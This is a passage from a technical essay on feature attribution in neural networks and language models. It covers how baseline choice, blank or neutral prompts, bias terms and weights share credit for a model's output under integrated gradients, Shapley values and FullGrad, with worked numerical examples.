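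Another option is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains, calculates integrated gradients separately for many baselines, for example samples from the training data, and averages the results. In this case the baseline output is also an average. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, prove this for any set of baselines x⁽ᵏ⁾ with weights wₖ that sum to 1:

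sum of the attributions = f(x; θ) − Σₖ wₖ·f(x⁽ᵏ⁾; θ)

The proof takes the weighted average of the completeness equations for the individual baselines, which leaves f(x; θ) unchanged and averages the baseline outputs.

The output on an average input generally differs from the average of the outputs. If f = x² and the baselines are 0 and 4, weighted equally, the average input is 2 and the baseline output is 4. An input of 3 gives an output of 9, so x receives a credit of 5. Averaging the outputs instead gives a baseline of (0 + 16)/2 = 8 and a credit of only 1. The two approaches agree for linear models such as f = 2x. If the training inputs average 2.5, the baseline output is 5 either way, and x = 3 receives a credit of 1. This model has no constant term, so the whole baseline output comes from its learned response to typical inputs. The choice of baseline inputs determines whether a learned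 response counts as part of the baseline output.

For a linear model with an intercept fitted by least squares, the average prediction on the training data equals the average outcome in those data. If the training data serve as the baselines, the baseline output is therefore the average outcome, and the attributions contain everything the model learned about why one case differs from another.

Tran and colleagues object to giving every baseline the same weight. They give more weight to baselines whose attributions rank features so well that masking only the top few lowers the output by a set proportion. They calculate these weights separately for each input, so the average baseline output can change from one input to the next while θ stays the same. For f = 2x with baselines 0 and 2, equal weights give a baseline output of 2, but weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give 1. The new weights raise the credit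 to x by 1, although the model has learned nothing new.

Averaging over baselines can also replace the comparison the analyst wanted. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) covers forecasts that banks rerun with new inputs. If the baseline is the first run's input, the attributions explain the change from the first forecast to the second. With a distribution of baselines, the attributions instead explain the gap between the second forecast and an average reference forecast.

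### Baselines chosen for a neutral prediction

*FRInGe* (2026) defines its reference point by the model's prediction instead of by an input. It follows earlier work in equating "no information" with maximum entropy, where the model gives every possible answer the same probability. This is stricter than requiring a score near zero for a single answer, because it rules out a picture that scores zero for "elephant" but near 1 for "microscope".

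For a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prediction with maximum entropy gives every token a log-probability of about −11.8. This number is the same for any parameters, so as a baseline output it contains nothing that the model learned. If the attributions sum to the difference from this baseline, they include even the learned preference for common words. With a blank prompt as the baseline, the baseline output would contain that preference to the extent that the model favours common words without any context. Both baselines are neutral, but the blank prompt removes only the content of the prompt, while the maximum-entropy prediction also removes the model's expectations.

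### Where the baseline output disappears from view

Some software displays the baseline output, so it does not always absorb learning "silently". SHAP, a package for calculating Shapley values, draws waterfall plots that start at the expected output over a set of background data, called the base value. Each row then moves the total up or down by one feature's Shapley value until it reaches the prediction. SHAP's *waterfall plot* demonstrates this with a model that predicts whether people earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. Although the base value is visible, the rows for the features still contain the learned responses.

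Heatmaps omit the baseline output. Ancona and colleagues describe these maps as having the same shape as the input, with red for positive attributions and blue for negative ones, so they have no position for a number that belongs to no feature. The way people draw the maps also prevents readers from adding up the colours to find how far the output moved from the baseline. The Unofficial Google Data Science post adjusts the brightness of each gradient image separately and notes that some would otherwise look nearly black. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" plots absolute values and caps them at the 99th percentile.

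Written explanations can also omit the baseline output. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" gives the correct formula for completeness, but then says that adding the importance scores recovers "the output value itself". Sundararajan and colleagues similarly write that integrated gradients add up to the final prediction score. In their molecule example, bonded pairs of atoms contribute 46 percent of the score and all other pairs contribute −3 percent, which leaves 57 percent for the individual atoms and the baseline output together. They recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, which would give the individual atoms nearly all of that 57 percent, but they do not report the baseline output for this network.

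Rescaling attributions to sum to 100 percent has a larger effect when the baseline output is large. Suppose an analyst uses a two-token prompt to explain the logits of two possible next tokens, a rare word and a common one. The numbers are again invented.

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline output | 0 | 8 |
| Credit to first token | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Credit to second token | 2.5 | 0.5 |
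| Output | 10 | 10 |
| Credit after rescaling | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% |

After rescaling, the two explanations look identical, even though the prompt raised the rare word's score by 10 and the common word's by only 2. Someone who sees only the percentages may conclude that the first token accounts for three quarters of the output in both cases, but for the common word it accounts for three quarters of the 2-point increase.

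Dividing by the output instead would give the common word's tokens 15 and 5 percent and leave 80 percent for the baseline. This is no better for logits, because adding 10 to every logit would raise the baseline's part to 90 percent without changing any prediction. Leaving the attributions in their original units and printing the output and the baseline output next to them is safer. This also avoids strange percentages when attributions have opposite signs. For example, attributions of 3 and −2 sum to 1, so rescaling turns them into 300 and −200 percent. For a language model, researchers can measure the baseline output that heatmaps and percentages omit by running the model on a blank prompt.

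## What language models output on blank and neutral prompts

A language model needs some input to predict a next token. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026), which adjusts how models choose their next word, needed a reference output independent of any particular prompt. In its implementation, an empty string gave the same output as the start token, a marker that precedes the first word of a text. The paper compared six ways of producing the reference, using 500 samples each of Wikipedia text and grade-school maths problems, and none was always best. Using "Answer:" as the reference prompt gave more correct maths answers than using the start token, but worse Wikipedia text.

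Integrated gradients can't use a lone start token as the baseline for a longer prompt. The baseline x′ must have the same number of coordinates as the input x, so it needs a filler at every position.

### What can stand in for missing text

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists several fillers: a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and the embeddings of special tokens for unknown words, masked words and padding (which makes short texts as long as others in a batch). Analysts can also use a neutral sentence, or average over many prompts. The model could receive only some of these as input.

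| Baseline | Could the model receive it? |
|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | Normally not, since no token has this embedding |
| Average embedding | Normally not, for the same reason |
| Padding or unknown-word token | Yes, if the vocabulary has one |
| Mask token | Yes, in models that learn by filling in masked words |
| Neutral sentence | Yes |
| Average over prompts | Each prompt is a possible input, but the average output need not belong to any of them |

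Default baselines differ too. Sarpong and Commey report that many implementations of gradient methods use zeros, while *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the padding embedding as the usual choice for text. Two programs can therefore give different attributions for the same model and prompt, so it is safer to set the baseline explicitly. Setting the embeddings to zero produces vectors that represent no token, but setting token indices to zero usually selects the first token in the vocabulary.

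The points on a line between two possible inputs are usually not possible inputs themselves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the line from the mask token to the actual token as a path of states the model was trained on. This seems too strong, because the model was trained on masked tokens and actual tokens but not on blends of the two. Shapley values avoid blends but still require prompts with some words missing.

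### How training makes a baseline neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues chose zero embeddings as the baseline because unimportant words tend to have short vectors after training. If they are right, the baseline is neutral only because of what the model learned. Suppose each coordinate starts as a random draw with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 8,192 coordinates per token, every vector then has a length close to 1.8, whether the token is "the" or "France". A vector's distance from zero doesn't indicate the token's importance until training has shortened some vectors more than others.

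The learned lengths also affect the shares directly. With a baseline of zero, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in front of the integral is the embedding's coordinate xᵢ, so a token with a short vector tends to get little credit. The argument from length is weaker for models that rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer uses them.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in its integrated gradients for text and speculated that the zero baseline was to blame. The special tokens have problems of their own. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. The paper prefers the mask token, which has learned to replace any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests that training may have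 changed the padding embedding. It measured the model's output on prompts made entirely of one filler:

| Filler | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The paper recommends the mask token because its output is nearly zero on longer prompts. But several of these outputs exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, and an output of zero does not necessarily mean that the model has no preference. The measurements do show that baseline output depends on length, so the same filler can produce quite different baselines for short and long prompts.

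### Removing the question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured how well a network answered questions about images with some or all of the question's words removed. Given the full questions, the network chose among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data and was right 61.1 percent of the time. With the original image and only padding in place of the question, it kept 44.3 percent of that accuracy, answering about 27 percent of all questions correctly. With every word except "color" deleted, it kept more than half of its original accuracy.

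Mudrakarta and colleagues also used the empty question as their baseline for integrated gradients. When the network answered correctly without the question, the baseline output already favoured the correct answer because of the image and what the network had learned about likely answers. They omitted all cases where removing the question left the top answer unchanged, since they considered the attributions uninformative there. This is reasonable for studying question words, but readers who see only the remaining cases may overestimate how often the question decides the answer.

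"Did the Model Understand the Question?" also studies a network that answers questions about tables by choosing a short program of operations, such as picking the first row. On average, 36.9 percent of the operations it chose for a question matched those it chose for the same table with an empty question. For tables of medal counts, the program it chose for an empty question often included a step that drops the last row, which usually holds the totals.

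Mudrakarta and colleagues then applied integrated gradients to the default programs, and the method credited column names such as "rank", "gold" and "silver". An analyst can thus explain a baseline output with a second attribution, but that attribution only credits another part of the input. Neither attribution credits the network's parameters, even though the network had to learn to drop the last row of medal tables.

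In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 more recent language models only the answer choices for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 also scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

Another possible reason, besides a learned preference for certain answers, is that the models infer the missing question. In their written reasoning, they often guessed the question and then answered it. When they did this on ARC, the guess matched the original question in 83 percent of the successful cases and 9 percent of the failures. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not reflect how the models reached their answers. If it does, deleting a question can leave much of its information in the prompt, and the baseline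 output then includes the effect of that information.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) obtained 51 percent accuracy on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of ten-choice questions about images, from the answer choices alone, without the image or the question. Guessing would give 10 percent. The paper notes that a model given the question does not necessarily use such shortcuts, so this figure is better evidence about the benchmark than about any model's usual reasoning.

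Models can also describe images that nobody gave them. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests for this by asking visual questions with no image and no warning, and has GPT-5 judge whether the response mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. For 46.1 percent of the questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, so a single model would usually score lower. The image improved accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in one domain and by 77.3 in another. The paper's explanation is that a model can come close to the lowest possible training loss by learning which answers usually follow which questions and ignoring the image.

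### Correcting for the answer to "N/A"

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured a model's bias toward particular answers so they could correct for it. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with two labelled film reviews, the first negative and the second positive, followed by a review to classify. When they replaced the last review with "N/A", which supports neither label, GPT-3 still gave Positive a probability of 61.8 percent.

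Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A". Suppose the model gives a real review 60 percent Positive and 40 percent Negative. Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities, 61.8 and 38.2 percent, gives about 0.97 for Positive and 1.05 for Negative. The corrected answer is Negative because the review made Positive slightly less likely than "N/A" did, even though Positive had the higher original probability.

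In logarithms, this division becomes a subtraction:

log p(label | review) − log p(label | "N/A")

If the output is the label's log-probability and the "N/A" prompt is the baseline, the attributions sum to exactly the label's log-probability on the actual prompt minus its log-probability on the "N/A" prompt. Zhao and colleagues' correction therefore selects the label with the largest total attribution, although they did not calculate attributions.

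In its main experiments, "Calibrate Before Use" averaged the probabilities from three inputs without content ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string) and used the average to correct the model's predictions. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic, with no examples in the prompt, rose from 43.9 to 73.9 percent. Most other results improved, but a few got slightly worse. Accuracy also depended on the choice of neutral input. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, it was 66.5 percent without correction, 69.1 percent with "the" as the neutral input and 79.4 percent with "the man."

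The preference for Positive in the "N/A" prompt may not come from training alone, because the prompt still contained the two labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tends to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt, and the last label was Positive. They also found that GPT-3 favors words that are common in the training data. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". If a baseline keeps part of the prompt, its output can reflect both effects.

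### What models fall back on

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, traced the preference for common words to the final scoring matrix of recent language models. They split each token's logit into two parts, apart from a constant that is the same for every token:

logit = λ × log(frequency in the training text) + part that depends on the context

λ measures how strongly the model relies on word frequency for a given prediction, where 1 is full strength and 0 is none. The matrix does not encode word frequencies before training. In the Pythia models, which have public copies from different stages of training, the frequencies appeared within a few thousand steps.

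For prompts that ended in "we can find the", λ rose as the opening became vaguer, from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". In Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell as the text went on, but it stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens. A longer prompt alone therefore does not reduce the model's reliance on frequency.

Because λ changes with the prompt, this learned preference also affects the attributions. Suppose a common token is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, so their log-frequencies differ by about 4.6. If λ is 1 on a blank prompt and 0.2 on the actual prompt (invented values), frequency gives the common token a lead of 4.6 on the blank prompt and 0.9 on the actual one. The attributions for the common token's overall lead must then include a total of −3.7 for this drop. The prompt tokens receive this negative credit even though the preference came from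 training.

Models also tend to write about particular subjects when the prompt doesn't give them a topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 models using 36 short, topic-free prompts, such as "Actually," some of which contained only punctuation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1 percent of the time and mathematics 24.6 percent. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1 percent. DeepSeek produced religious text 4.6 percent of the time, and GPT-OSS less than 0.05 percent. A prompt that looks neutral to a person can therefore produce very different baseline outputs in different models.

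Kwon and Zou removed the markers that chat software normally adds around a user's message. With the markers, models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. For a chat model, keeping or removing these markers in the baseline can matter as much as what replaces the words of the prompt.

### "The capital of France is" with two baselines

The effect of the baseline on the five-word prompt is easiest to see with a few invented log-probabilities for the next token.

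| Prompt | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| All words blank | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Only "France" present | −7.2 | −9.7 |
| Only "France" blank | −5.2 | −5.7 |
| Full prompt | −0.2 | −6.7 |

The first baseline replaces only "France". Zhao and colleagues used similar inputs for factual questions, such as "N/A was born in". The log-probability of "Paris" rises from −5.2 to −0.2, so "France" gets a credit of 5 and the other four words get 0.

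The second baseline blanks the whole prompt, which leaves a difference of 10 to divide. The Shapley calculation is shorter if "France" is one player and the other four words together are another. "France" adds 3 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 4. The other words add 5 or 7, so their share is 6.

Suppose training had taught the model everything except the link between France and Paris, so that "France" had no effect on the score for "Paris". The full prompt would give −5.2, and both baseline outputs would stay the same. "France" would get 0 with either baseline, and the other words would get 5 with the blank prompt. Learning the link therefore adds 5 to the output. All 5 go to "France" with the baseline that replaces only that word, while the blank prompt gives 4 to "France" and 1 to the other words. Neither baseline gives any credit to the parameters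 that store the link, so finding them requires other methods.

### Why "Paris" and not "Rome"

With the blank baseline, the other four words get more credit than "France", largely because they make any capital city more likely. To find out why the model chose Paris over another capital, an analyst can compute attributions for a contrastive target, such as the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

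*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used contrasts to find which label an input feature supports, and against which alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended three existing methods to next-token predictions, such as GPT-2's continuation of "Can you stop the dog from". The paper reports that multiplying gradients by inputs without a contrast usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which does little to explain why the model predicted one word rather than another.

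For methods that satisfy linearity, the contrastive attributions are the attributions for "Paris" minus those for "Rome". With the blank prompt as the baseline, the invented numbers give:

| | "Paris" | "Rome" | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline output | −10.2 | −10.7 | 0.5 |
| Credit to "France" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Credit to the other four words | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Output | −0.2 | −6.7 | 6.5 |

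On their own, the other four words raise the scores of both cities by 5, which cancels in the contrast. They still get a credit of 2 because "France" favours "Paris" over "Rome" more strongly when the prompt asks for a capital. If the baseline replaces only "France", that token gets the whole contrast of 6. The learned link is still credited mainly or entirely to "France", because using a contrast changes which output is explained, while credit is still divided only among prompt tokens.

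A contrast also removes anything that adds the same amount to both scores, such as a constant added to every logit, so logits and log-probabilities give the same result. Unequal preferences do not cancel, so the model's slight preference for "Paris" on the blank prompt remains in the baseline output as 0.5. If one city's name were much more common than the other's, a change in λ between the blank prompt and the full prompt would also affect the contrastive attributions.

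## Giving gradient credit to biases and weights

The most direct way to credit a parameter is to multiply it by the output's gradient with respect to it, which takes only one backward pass. Researchers have done this mainly for biases, the constants that layers add after multiplying by their weights, because biases account for the difference between the output and the sum of the inputs' gradient-times-input scores.

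If f = w·x + b, with w = 2, x = 3 and b = 4, the output is 10, but x times its gradient is only 6. The missing 4 is the bias, which integrated gradients with a baseline of x = 0 doesn't attribute to the input because it is already in the baseline output.

### Why one number per input is too few

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that this gap is unavoidable for any method that returns one number per input. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and one bias, so a list of D attributions has one fewer number than the function has parameters.

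Srinivas and Fleuret extend the argument to piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. Such a function divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. A method has "weak dependence" on inputs if its attributions are the same for every input in a region and depend only on that region's weights and bias. The plain gradient has this property. They also use a looser form of completeness, which requires only that some formula recovers the output from the input and its attributions. With a baseline, the formula must recover the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, using both inputs and their attributions.

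Their proposition is that no method with one number per input can satisfy both requirements for piecewise-linear functions in general. Under weak dependence, the method turns the D + 1 numbers of a region's formula into D attributions, so two different formulas must share the same attributions. The plain gradient, for example, gives 2 for both 2x + 4 and 2x + 7. Completeness would then require both formulas to give the same output throughout the region, which is impossible. (Strictly, the proof needs attributions that change continuously with the parameters, because one could otherwise store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits. No practical method does this.)

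A baseline solves the problem only if the biases cancel. They do in w·x + b, where subtracting the baseline output removes b. In a deep network, moving from the baseline to the input switches some ReLUs on and others off, which changes how much each bias adds to the output. Subtracting the baseline output therefore doesn't remove the biases' full contribution.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

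| Input | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where x₁ has three times the slope of x₂, yet x₁ gets less credit than x₂ at the first input and the same credit at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Their function drops to 0 in the remaining regions, so no ReLU network could reproduce it exactly, but x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) is continuous and gives the same table. The attributions make sense as an account of how the output rose from 0, since x₂ contributed more at the start of the line. They mislead only if someone reads them as the output's current sensitivity to each input.

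### Adding the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give the biases credit too. For a ReLU network with biases b, they prove that

f(x; b) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

The terms on the right are the full gradients. The identity holds because ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k. Multiplying the input and every bias by k therefore multiplies every activation and the output by k, so f(kx; kb) = k·f(x; b). Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives the identity. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) derives it differently. For any given input, each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it, so the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications, and each bias reaches the output through the matrices that come after it.

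Srinivas and Fleuret apply the identity to f(x) = a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1, the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show that a plain gradient can miss a cause.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from 0, credit to x | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full gradients, credit to x | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full gradients, credit to a | 1 | 1 |
| Full gradients, credit to b | −1 | 0 |

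At x = 2, b − x is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. Small changes to x or b don't affect the output, so full gradients attribute the whole output to a, while integrated gradients attribute it to x.

Srinivas and Fleuret object that the credit integrated gradients gives to x depends on the choice of baseline, and they argue for also crediting some of the function's parameters. But full gradients also have a baseline. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input when scaling all of a function's arguments by k scales its output by k. Every ReLU network meets this condition if we count its biases as arguments, and full gradients are then integrated gradients with both the inputs and the biases starting at zero.

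The two methods disagree at x = 2 because they start from different values. If a and b stay at 1 while x rises from 0, x produces the whole change in the output. If all three rise from 0 together, b − x is negative throughout, and the output equals a.

Weak dependence also gives full gradients a disadvantage. Just below x = 1, x gets a credit of almost 1 and b gets −1. Just above x = 1, both get 0, although the output has hardly changed.

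The weights that multiply inputs and activations still receive no credit. In the example with an output of 10, full gradients give 6 to x and 4 to b, and have no entry for w. A layer that turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others has about 67 million weights and only 8,192 biases. In a network without biases, the identity reduces to gradient times input, and the inputs again get all the credit.

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a bias's credit as a score for its neuron, and do not present it as credit for training. They want to capture groups of pixels that matter together. For example, a bicycle is still recognisable if any one pixel is missing, but not if a whole wheel is.

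Some of the credited biases aren't learned parameters. For activation functions other than ReLU, Srinivas and Fleuret call the difference between the output and slope times input an implicit bias. The function z² has no parameters, but at z = 3 its output is 9 and its slope is 6, so slope times input is 18 and the implicit bias is −9. Completeness then holds by definition. Implicit biases also include the running averages in batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from many examples. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. A NeurIPS 2019 peer reviewer considered implicit biases the new part of the paper, since others had already credited ordinary biases this way.

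### How much the biases contribute

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model using only its bias term classified more than 30 percent of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, citing *Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019). Guessing would give about 1 percent, since CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

The bias term is the constant in the linear formula that the network follows for a particular image. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes note in their slides that it results from both the weights and the biases of the layers. For example, the network 2·ReLU(3x + 1) equals 6x + 2 when its ReLU is on, so its bias term is 2, a weight of 2 times a bias of 1. When the ReLU is off, the bias term is 0. The bias term therefore depends on the image, which determines which ReLUs are on, so the 30 percent is not the accuracy of a model that never sees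 the image. It shows that the part of the output that gradient times input omits can contain a lot of information about the right answer, but it doesn't measure what bias parameters can do by themselves.

How much biases contribute also varies between designs. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares image models that differ in how they normalise activations. In models with batch or instance normalisation, the bias terms accounted for most of the gap between the top two predictions. They did not seem decisive with layer normalisation, and with position normalisation they seemed to favour the second prediction. The paper also found that models can compensate for missing biases by using reliable input features, such as the edges of the image.

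Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers, with and without biases, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five.

| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

These small losses show that a network can learn to do without biases, but not that a network trained with biases makes little use of them. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, tested this by setting the biases to zero in more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers. Five of the six networks without batch normalisation lost less than 1 percent, but removing the biases destroyed the performance of most of the other classifiers. When she instead gradually reduced the biases of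 ResNet-50 while retraining it, the network recovered more than 99 percent of its performance.

In the networks without batch normalisation, removing the biases hardly changed accuracy but shrank all the class scores by roughly the same factor. This made the networks less certain but left the ranking of the classes almost unchanged. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, while attribution divides up the score itself, so biases can matter more for attribution than the small losses in accuracy suggest.

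Grabska-Barwińska also gives an example in which the biases contributed more than the entire output. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a gazelle a score of 18.3 for the correct class. She multiplied each activation by its slope and added up the products within each layer. At many layers the sum was negative, so the biases above those layers must have contributed more than 18.3. In the network retrained without biases, the sum at every layer was 20.2, which was exactly that network's score.

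### Whether bias credit improves explanations

Srinivas and Fleuret combine their credits into one picture, which they call FullGrad. In a convolutional network, each filter applies its bias at every position in the image, so the bias's credits form a small map. They take the absolute values, rescale each map, enlarge it to the size of the image and add up the maps. They leave out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position. FullGrad therefore puts the credit for biases back onto the pixels, and the result no longer adds up to the output.

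They tested the pictures by blacking out the pixels that each method scored lowest, which should barely affect a classifier if the scores are right. FullGrad changed the output less than four other methods, including integrated gradients. In a second test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell the most when those pixels were selected using FullGrad's scores. They acknowledge that neither test is perfect, because black pixels create artificial edges and a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. FullGrad also did poorly at finding the pixels that distinguish a handwritten 8 from a 3, because that task depends on signs, which are lost when taking absolute values.

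Grabska-Barwińska thinks FullGrad succeeds because it combines many layers, not because it credits biases. She removed pixels until the classifier changed its answer and compared each map with maps made for other images. Maps based on activations did better than maps based on biases at every layer of VGG-16, and combining the activation maps of just the top three layers beat FullGrad. The comparison with FullGrad is slightly unfair because her version combined the credits within each layer before processing them, whereas the original processes each filter separately.

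Her experiment with ResNet-50 is a better test of whether completeness matters. Without biases, the activations at each layer account for the whole output. The maps with positive and negative scores became more accurate, but the best maps of importance did not improve. She concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

Ruiz and colleagues point out that enlarging maps from intermediate layers makes them too coarse to show edges and textures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider it unknown how FullGrad would work on text. These tests only measure whether a map highlights the right pixels. Covering part of an image doesn't remove a bias, so the tests leave open whether a bias deserves the credit it gets.

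### Each layer can claim the whole output

The sums in the gazelle example are equal for a reason, and the equality holds for weights too. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) score each parameter by multiplying it by the slope along it. They use these scores to choose which parameters to remove to make a network smaller. The slope can be that of any single number calculated from the output, so we can use the output itself.

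Their first theorem is that, for a hidden neuron in a network with ReLUs or similar activation functions, the scores of the incoming parameters, including the bias, have the same sum as the scores of the outgoing weights. Suppose the neuron calculates z and outputs ReLU(z). Each incoming parameter's score is ∂f/∂z times its contribution to z, so the incoming scores add up to z × ∂f/∂z. By the same reasoning, the outgoing scores add up to ReLU(z) × ∂f/∂ReLU(z). The two sums are equal if the neuron is on, because ReLU(z) is then equal to z, and both are zero if it is off.

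Repeating this argument from neuron to neuron gives the second theorem. In a network without biases, the scores of any set of weights that exactly separates the input from the output add up to the same total, which is also the sum of gradient times input. Each layer of a simple network is such a set, so

Σ over inputs of xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over the weights of any one layer of w × ∂f/∂w = f

With biases, a layer's weights reach this total only together with the biases of that layer and all later ones.

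A small network without biases shows how the claims overlap. Let y = w₂·ReLU(w₁·x) with x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, so y = 0.5 × 6 = 3.

| | Value | Slope | Value × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| w₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |

Setting any of the three to zero would reduce y from 3 to 0, so you could credit each with the whole output. Gradient times input gives x all of the credit because it calculates only the first row. The three credits add up to 9, so they can't all be shares of the same 3.

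The theorems hold at any point in training, including before it starts. Even when the weights are still random, each layer's scores add up to the output, so a layer's total doesn't measure how much the layer has learned. The average score in a layer also depends on the layer's size, because a larger layer divides the same total among more weights. Tanaka and colleagues found that, for this reason, methods that score all the weights once and remove the lowest-scoring ones can delete the largest layer completely, after which the network can no longer learn.

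### Dividing the output between inputs and weights

To make the three claims compatible, we can treat x, w₁ and w₂ as players in a single attribution. The following calculation is derived here, using the result by Hesse and colleagues. All three move from zero to their actual values on one straight line, so at point α the output is

0.5α × 3α × 2α = 3α³

The slope along x at this point is 0.5α × 3α = 1.5α². Its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is 0.5, and x changes by 2, so x gets 1. The slope along w₁ is α², which averages 1/3, and w₁ changes by 3, so it also gets 1. The slope along w₂ is 6α², which averages 2, and w₂ changes by 0.5, so it gets 1 too. The shares now add up to 3. Shapley values give the same result, because the output stays at 0 until the last of the three is added, and each is last in a third of the orders.

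The calculation generalises to a simple ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases. Multiplying the input and all the weights by α multiplies the output by αᴸ⁺¹, with one factor for the input and one for each layer. Hesse and colleagues prove that if scaling all of a function's arguments by α multiplies its output by αᵏ, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by k. With k = L + 1, each input or weight θᵢ gets

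θᵢ × ∂f/∂θᵢ / (L + 1)

Before dividing, the credit for the inputs adds up to f, and so does the credit for each layer of weights. After the division, the inputs together get 1/(L + 1) of the output, and so does each layer. The inputs' share is a third with two layers and about 2 percent with 50.

Biases do not fit this formula, but the method still works. For the earlier function w·x + b, the three choices of players give:

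| Players | x | w | b | Baseline output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6 | – | – | 4 |
| Input and bias | 6 | – | 4 | 0 |
| Input, bias and weight | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Every row uses the same function and values. Adding b as a player only moves the 4 from the baseline output to b's credit, but adding w shifts half of x's credit to w.

### Limits of the equal shares

The prompt's share depends on the number of layers, even if some of them do nothing, so a 2 percent share in a 50-layer network doesn't mean that the prompt is responsible for 2 percent of the output. Suppose we give the small network another layer, which multiplies the ReLU's output by 1 and applies another ReLU. The new network gives the same output for every input, but the share of x falls from 1 to 0.75. This violates implementation invariance if we extend the axiom to joint attributions.

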